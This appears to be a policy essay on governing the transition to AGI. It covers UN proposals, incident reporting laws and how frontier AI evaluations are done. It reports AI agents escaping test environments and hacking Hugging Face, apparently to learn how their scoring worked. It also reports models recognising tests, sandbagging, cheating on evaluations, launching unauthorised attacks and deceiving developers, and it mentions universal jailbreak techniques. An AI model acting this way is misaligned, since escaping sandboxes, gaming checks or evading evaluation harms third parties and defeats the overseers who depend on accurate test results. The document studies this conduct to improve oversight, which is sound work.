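The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) consists of the Assembly's current president and all living former presidents, according to the Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025). The blogger dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, likens it to Britain's House of Lords. The Lords have more power, however, because they can delay legislation, whereas former presidents have no vote in the Assembly. Their advice may influence diplomats, but it is not a UN decision. Some press coverage, including NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, mistakenly attributed the Council's report to the UN itself.

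At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council called for a panel of AGI experts. Glenn chaired it. The other eight members included Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Jaan Tallinn, who was a founding engineer of Skype, and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The panel met online from January 2025 and took a first version of its report to the Council's meeting in Bratislava in April, which 14 former presidents attended, according to UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025). The final report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, came out on 28 May.

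The panel was eminent, but the Council had settled some of the conclusions in advance. The Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*, reproduces the terms of reference, in which the Council told the panel to stress the urgency of the matter and described a special session of the General Assembly as probably the quickest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. The panel then recommended a session devoted to AGI. Its agreement is better evidence about the technical risks, which its members know well, than about whether a special session is the right response.

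The panel listed four items for the session to consider:

- a Global AGI Observatory, to track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings;
- an international system to identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI;
- a UN framework convention, with tiers of risk and red lines;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, perhaps resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

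The observatory and the certification system are separate, as in the Carnegie Council's framework. The observatory would draw on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. Its work would resemble the early-warning task that scored well in the Delphi study. The 2025 report does not say whether the observatory would collect evidence for certifiers or have any right to information from companies.

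The panel wrote only two sentences about certification. It asks for a certification system and says that verifying AGI's alignment with human values, its "controlled and non-deceptive behavior" and its secure development is essential for international trust. Neither sentence specifies a certifier, a standard or a penalty. The report does not include the 2023 plan for the UN to certify national licensing, and it mentions licensing only as one of the measures that the convention might require. The certificate now seems to apply to the AGI itself.

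That makes the old objection about proving alignment more serious, and the panel supplied some of the evidence for it. It wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. It also cited a finding that one of Anthropic's models could often detect when its alignment was being evaluated. A system that behaves well because it has detected a test could deceive a certifier into certifying it as non-deceptive. An honest certifier would have to refuse to certify AGI systems or certify something more modest, such as the security of the building where the company keeps the model.

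It is also unclear which systems would need a certificate. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for the Council, Glenn (2026) calls systems that only match or surpass human intelligence "early AGI" and notes that some people think they already exist. He says "mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly, might be two to five years away. Certification might have to cover products already on sale if it began with early AGI, but there would be nothing to certify yet if it began with mid AGI.

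### After May 2025

In September 2024, before the panel existed, the Assembly's president received the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA*, which had 230 signatures and called for a special session on AGI. According to Mindplex, the letter also called for a committee of willing states to draft a convention.

On the day the 2025 report came out, the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the Assembly's president had received it, that discussions about implementing it were under way, and that official briefings should follow within months. In late September Glenn was in New York, where the Council dined with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that briefings for the member states were still being arranged. The Millennium Project reported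 that the Council had adopted a declaration that mentioned AGI, and hoped that an informal group of countries would take up the subject. By November Glenn went further than the report, wanting the Assembly to agree to the four items rather than just consider them, and to complete the work, including national licensing systems, within three years.

The Club of Rome, an international group best known for warning about the limits to economic growth, took up the campaign on 16 March 2026. More than thirty people, including Glenn, signed its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which also went to the Secretary-General and the co-chairs of the scientific panel. They asked for a briefing on the report and its "immediate distribution" to member states. Apparently neither had happened in the ten months since the report reached the president's office. In the accompanying press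 release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn complained that the scientific panel would take a year to produce its first findings.

The president could not have granted the main request alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states asks for one, so without the Security Council the campaign needs about a hundred governments to make the request. Glenn seemed aware of this in his briefing of May 2026. His list of ideas for discussion included a request from member states for the session and a draft resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" to study the feasibility of an agency. A year after the report, its supporters had not yet found anyone to start the study.

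The briefing also included a discouraging message from Bengio, who wrote that the UN's scientific panel had no working group on AGI, though one group was looking at misalignment and related safety questions. He said that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and that members with ties to industry and "ordinary academics" resisted discussing more hypothetical risks. The panel has 40 members, according to UN India's *AI explained*. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) lists the seven subjects of the panel's first assessment, in July, which range from child safety to economics and do not include AGI by name.

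An accident in July 2026 soon changed the panel's priorities. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident and the risk of losing human control. Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reported that the brief warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. In that month's general debate, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

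Even so, the Assembly does not appear to have called a special session on AGI or begun work on the certification system, and the United States opposes any global scheme to control AI. The scientific panel has come closest to doing what Glenn's group wanted from an observatory, but its brief appeared two months after the break-in, too late to give early warning of it.

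## Monitoring AI research and systems in use

The proposals call for AI research to be "tracked" or "monitored", which could mean anything from subscribing to journals to stationing inspectors in laboratories. Only the more intrusive methods could have produced a warning of the July break-in, whose first signs appeared about six weeks earlier. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An AI observatory could not have learned this from the papers published that month.

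### From public papers to inspectors

The lightest form of supervision is to read what researchers and companies publish. This requires no legal powers but misses whatever companies keep private. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, note that an earlier international report on advanced AI, commissioned by the British government and led by Bengio, used only published sources and had no way to receive confidential information from companies. Laws can make companies publish a little more. New York's RAISE Act will require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report on it, and the largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

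Governments could also require developers to give notice of large training runs, stating who is training the model, how much computing power the run will use, and when and where it will take place. The developer knows all this, and the data centre's owner knows enough to expose a false notice. Companies would give notice only if the law required it, or if suppliers made it a condition of selling chips or computing time. New York will register companies rather than training runs, and the duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of total computation. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Such a notice could have revealed the existence of the research model behind the break-in,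 which OpenAI never meant to release, but not how the model behaved.

To find that out, an observatory would need test results, records of what the model did and perhaps access to the model itself, all of which the developer holds. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models and order corrective measures. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Next Web reported that the unit exercising these powers had only 36 people. The evaluation organisation METR studied more than a thousand records of agents' activity from the break-in alone. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis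 to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR's investigation is also the closest thing so far to an inspection inside a laboratory. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them, set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that some of its judgement calls in drafting took account of the risk that companies might stop inviting investigators, a risk that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face.

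California may create something like a right to inspect AI laboratories. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include compulsory independent testing and verification while a company trains, develops and deploys a model. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The state could hardly enforce such a cap without knowing what happens inside laboratories. California can impose these duties because the companies operate there, but an international observatory has no territory, so its inspectors could enter a laboratory only if the company agreed or the host country's law allowed it.

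### How an incident register works

An incident register is less intrusive. It records events in a standard form so that readers can compare them and notice patterns. The OECD compiles its register from news reports, using software to group articles that seem to describe the same event. The register includes incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, and hazards, in which one could plausibly have led to harm. In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common reporting form with 29 criteria, which is voluntary for governments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require developers to report incidents.

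| | OECD | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | News coverage | Developers, who must report, and members of the public, who may | Developers, who must report |
| Trigger | Actual or plausible harm | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | None | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
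| Public access | Open to everyone | No access to reports; an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No access under the public records law |

The four reporting triggers are narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three require actual harm. These cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and catastrophes such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the developer need not report this if it occurred in a test designed to provoke it or does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

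Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, without the information a report is supposed to supply. They would extend reporting to unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. A broader trigger would produce many more reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state did not intend to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by asking for little information about most events and imposing heavier reporting duties only for the most serious.

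The state laws currently require little information about an event. According to Arnold and Llerena, a report needs hardly more than the date and a brief summary. They would also want to know how well the developer had secured its test environment, which safeguards it had turned off, how long it took to notice the problem and warn the victims, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The Decoder reported that METR would also ask whether a particular training run had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would work. Answering these questions could take months, so a register needs a short first notice, followed by fuller versions.

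The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. California counts the days from "discovery". OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later, within either state's deadline. However, its team had seen the message board in late May, and 15 days from then would have ended before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July were unaware of the board or did not grasp its importance. If discovery means that senior managers understand a problem, a company has longer to report when its staff are slow to inform them. A register could avoid this by counting from when any employee first sees the relevant facts.

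Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it limits what others can learn. California's officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The annual summary must be anonymized and aggregated (Goodwin, 2025). Because few companies build frontier models, a detailed summary would often identify the developer, so the published version will probably be vague. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Narayan suggests a secure channel between states, using a platform that financial regulators already have. Arnold and Llerena write that the EU may share confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. An international observatory is not a country, so it might need a separate arrangement.

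Duplicate reports make incidents look more common than they are. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. A register that received both reports would have counted two incidents until somebody noticed that they described the same one. The count could have risen again when other affected services filed reports. Registers built from news articles have the same problem, and also give more weight to events that journalists find interesting.

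Incidents that developers don't report are harder to correct for. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and this became public only when Reuters reported it months later. OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". To encourage reporting, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

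An empty register is therefore ambiguous. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee in California's lower house, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Requiring companies to file regular reports, even when nothing has happened, would help, because a company would then have to make a false statement to hide an incident.

### An entry for the July 2026 break-in

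At the end of August 2026, an entry for the break-in might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, 16 July (breach); OpenAI, 21 July (its role) |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 26 August |
| Dates | Attack began on 11 July and wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July | METR, 26 August |
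| Scale | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board; about 700 joined the attack | METR, 26 August |
| Other services affected | Four accounts on four services, which OpenAI did not name | OpenAI, 28 July |
| Harm | Loss of limited private data; no known injuries | OpenAI, 26 August |
| Developer's detection | Security alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
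| Apparent motive | To learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked | METR, 26 August |
| Duty to report in California | None, because the event "did not meet the threshold" | California's emergency office, 10 August |
| Still open | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and its response were adequate | Outside the scope of METR's investigation |

Several of these facts changed as the reports came in. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) dated the start of the attack to 9 July and described the agents as looking for the answers to their test. METR later concluded that they were mostly trying to understand the scoring. Forlini also covered a report that the agents had entered the systems of another company, Modal. Hugging Face then corrected that report, saying the agents had reached a program that one of Modal's customers was running.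 An entry completed within 72 hours and never revised would have been wrong or blank in most of these fields.

The last row matters most for preventing a repeat, but METR could not fill it in. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. Their investigation also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

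OpenAI itself has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the break-in, but it might not include the takeover of a dormant German wiki that held no confidential information. It would probably also leave out the message board in May, the case most important for a register to record.

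An international register could have matched Hugging Face's report with OpenAI's, kept track of the unanswered questions and alerted affected services in other countries, though it would not have informed the public much sooner. It might also have prompted other developers to check their own systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests the problem was not confined to one company.

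*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article and so a weak source, quotes a European Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. If so, a shared register could also have passed the warning to other governments.

An entry in late May or early July would have helped more, but only if the register had accepted near misses inside a laboratory and somebody at OpenAI had recognised one. What triggered an entry would have mattered more than whether the register was international.

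### The UN panel as an observatory

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, not to run a register. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and may add briefs on particular subjects. It does not cover military AI. The UN has to support it from existing resources, though governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are public. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand data, so companies can refuse its requests.

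The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Secretary-General later proposed the panel's 40 members. He had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". US opposition matters more for this panel than it would for most UN bodies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States and its government could do most to help the panel obtain information.

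The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and they finished their first report by early July. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives the kind of overview that an observatory should provide. For example, it reports an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests, and that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous ones. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The panel says that institutions that could assess AI independently "remain embryonic", and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

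OpenAI opened its internal security incident on 5 July, the day before governments met in Geneva to hear the panel's findings. The report warned about agents that violate instructions, but no one writing it could have known that a striking example was under way in San Francisco. The panel moved quickly, publishing its brief on the incident less than four weeks after METR and OpenAI released their detailed accounts on 26 August. Most of the two-month delay between the break-in and the brief was spent waiting for the facts, and a larger staff would not have shortened that wait much.

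The panel therefore fills much of an observatory's role in assessment, but it cannot check what companies tell it. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded. The Assembly may then reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its session beginning in September 2027, when it could add a right to request information. American opposition makes that unlikely, and such a right would not oblige anyone to provide the information.

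In 2024, before the panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. A body that includes every government will be slow, and one that covers every country's concerns will struggle to focus on the most advanced systems. A body that insists on peer-reviewed research will miss the most current information, which companies hold. They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write an annual one on advanced AI, perhaps under the OECD, the International Science Council or a network of national AI safety institutes.

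The Assembly instead chose a broad annual report by scientists, without line-by-line approval by governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy of government involvement. Bengio's complaint that most panel members were more concerned with present harms is consistent with the first concern. The American vote is consistent with the second, although the United States might also have opposed a panel run by governments. The Assembly's choice looks better on speed, since line-by-line approval would probably have delayed the September brief by months.

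Their argument is about scientific agreement, but the case for dividing the work is at least as strong for incident reporting. An observatory built around the panel would need a partner that could compel companies to report and was willing to share those reports. The European Commission comes closest, but the panel's job is to publish, and the Commission can share confidential reports only under agreements that protect them.

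## Testing high-risk systems

Evaluators try to find failures in AI systems before they happen, whereas an incident register records them afterward. Every plan for certifying AI systems depends on evaluators' work, but the plans include little detail about how to do it. An evaluator has to choose which systems to examine, specify the harm to test for, decide what result would be bad enough to act on, obtain access, run the tests and report how uncertain the results are. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous system look safe.

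### Choosing the systems

Nobody can test every AI system, so a certifier needs a rule for deciding which ones count as high-risk. One way is to classify systems by use, as the EU's AI Act does when it treats software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers as high-risk. This suits a product with a single purpose, such as a model that sorts emergency patients. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may write advertisements for one customer and advise doctors for another.

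The EU's and New York's rules for frontier developers instead rely on the computing power used in training. A company can work out this figure before training starts, and an official can check it without understanding the model. The figure is only a rough guide to danger, because a model's abilities can grow after training. In late 2024, software that let models use tools and break up a task raised their average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In mid-2026, AISI also found that letting an agent use more computing power during a test changes which tasks it can solve.

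Choosing systems by capability comes closest to addressing the real concern, but an evaluator has to test a system to learn what it can do. A certifier could use computing power to choose models for a short first test, then use the results to decide which ones need longer testing. How a model is used would matter again when a customer deployed it.

### Naming the harm and setting a threshold

Because "dangerous" is too vague to test, an evaluator has to describe who or what would cause the harm, and by what steps. One of AISI's scenarios is a model that breaks into a company's network and takes it over without human help. The institute tests for this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone.

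The evaluator also needs a threshold, preferably one written down before anyone sees the results. OpenAI has one for "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. Evaluators could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

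Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A useful side effect of requiring a developer to act unless it can rule out the danger is that the developer cannot avoid acting by running weak tests, as it could if the rule required proof of danger.

A model that reaches a threshold can still pass, however. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model, with safeguards, in November 2026. The rating determines how much protection a model needs, and a certifier would still have to judge whether the protection was good enough.

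People who have seen the same evidence can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. An international certifier would have the same arguments with more parties. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They suggest that the UN build a common baseline from existing documents, but several of these, such as the OECD's AI principles, contain no testable thresholds.

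### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Evaluators ask three different questions about a model, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

| Type of test | What the evaluator does | What the result can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gives the model tools, time and encouragement to do its best | After a success, that the model can do the task | After a failure, whether more time or better tools would have helped |
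| Tendency | Gives the model a job and a chance to misbehave | How often it misbehaved in those situations | What it does in other situations, or when it believes nobody is testing it |
| Safeguards | Tries to get forbidden help from the model | How much skilled effort the attempt took | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |

A certificate that a model *cannot* do something is the hardest kind to justify, because failure in a capability test is weak evidence, whereas success is strong evidence. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30% and AISI had made only three attempts, the chance of three failures would have been 0.7³, or about a third. AISI might then have reported that no model could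 complete the range.

Tendency tests are most useful for comparing models. In September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That is a good reason to worry about the newer model, but the rate of attacks may be different in real use.

Safeguards differ in how much effort they take to break. By late 2025 AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but for some kinds of malicious request its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released within six months of it. A certificate could truthfully report how long a skilled team needed to break a system's safeguards, but the result would soon be out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique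 that worked against the best-defended systems. It produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any subject.

### Getting access

How much an evaluator can learn depends largely on what the developer provides. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR (2026) access to the model and its written reasoning for ten business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft summary, although METR approved the final text. In such a review, evaluators can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but they mostly accept its measurements without verifying them.

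Some developers have since offered more. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It wants outside experts who hold no equity in the company to examine this material and publish their conclusions.

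METR was then in the middle of its most ambitious study so far, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free.

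Readers can check little of this work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, and METR's agreement with the company let it tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the missing information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company accelerates its research would help a rival do the same.

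Even with a good reason for the redactions, the public has to trust METR on how well the evidence supports its conclusions. A second evaluator would need the same access to check those conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An international certifier with such access to several companies would also hold the secrets of competitors, and each company would want to know who else worked at the certifier.

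### What a clean result proves

Once evaluators have access to a system, they need to run enough trials. Suppose they test a hospital's triage model on the records of 300 patients, and it never sends anyone who needs immediate care to the back of the queue. The model could still make many dangerous errors in regular use.

Let *p* be the true rate of such errors. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so that

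(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean trials, it is 1%. If hospitals used the model for a million patients, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 dangerous errors. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The evaluators would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one error in a million.

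Attackers can get past a safeguard that rarely fails by trying many times. If it fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that would be tolerable in a customer-service chatbot could therefore be far too high for a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon.

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information, which is often untrue. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this kind of consistency at Google. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, most of them about images. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People typically needed a minute to answer the original question in each family, and individuals answered 91% of these correctly.

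The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. From the six answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four variants of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try to 29.4 points behind. These figures don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

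GPT-6.2 Astra's scores show why repeated trials can mislead. Its accuracy was 97.8%, so if its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Its score for answering the same question correctly four times was 97.5%, almost the same as for answering it once, so repeating a question gave the researchers very little new information. If evaluators reached 300 trials by asking a model like this 75 questions four times each, they might get only 75 trials' worth of information, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 4% instead of 1%.

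Testing new variants of a question is a better use of the evaluators' time than repeating the same one. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, so a test with a single version of each question would miss many weaknesses. Repeats are still worthwhile for models whose answers change from one run to the next.

Test results also depend on a model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score fell from 68% to 35% when the researchers had it reason less before answering. If a hospital chose this cheaper setting, results from tests at the higher setting would no longer apply.

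The researchers also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. In a test of whether a model helps terrorists, a refusal would normally count as a success. Evaluators therefore have to publish what they count as success and failure so that others can compare their percentages.

A larger sample does not help if the trials are unlike real use. If the 300 patients were all adults at one city hospital, the 1% bound does not apply to children, or to a rural clinic where nurses write shorter notes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to consider the setting in which people will use a system and to choose tests that reflect real interactions with it.

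### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a water pump, an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that any had tried it without being told to. Models have become much more capable since then, so that lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

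The calculation can be invalid if the model recognises test cases. Suppose the triage model detects that 270 of its 300 cases are tests and handles them with special care. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it treats the patients as real, so the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all 300, the test provides no bound. Evaluators cannot reliably count the recognised cases, because a model may detect a test without indicating this in its output.

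An incident at AISI shows how hard test results can be to interpret. During a routine cyber test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission, and AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. If a model believes the whole test is fictional, an attack is weaker evidence of how it would treat targets it knows are real. If a later model attacked less often but recognised more tests, it might be behaving better only in tests.

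Evaluators have some ways to detect whether a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not doing so. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warns that this approach will need considerable work as models improve. The approach also depends on the company answering honestly and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is actually doing.

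The review of GPT-5's reasoning also found many cases of cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it seem less capable, so evaluators cannot assume that their scores are always too high or always too low. They have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

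### Reporting the uncertainty

AISI's test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, shows how many qualifications even a clear result needs. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

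Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because a model that breaks in four times out of five is already dangerous. More runs would not have been expensive either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in model usage, so 300 runs would have cost about $50,000.

The conditions of the test matter more. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. Both made the attack easier than it would be against an alert company. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could make them do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) discloses these limits and still concludes that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems fair for the part of OpenAI's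 definition about new attacks on well-defended targets. But one simulated network cannot show that a model could break into "many" real ones, even with another 288 runs on the same faulty setup.

In its Anthropic study, METR estimated that scores on the company's main index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR settled on a figure of about two and would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the confidence interval.

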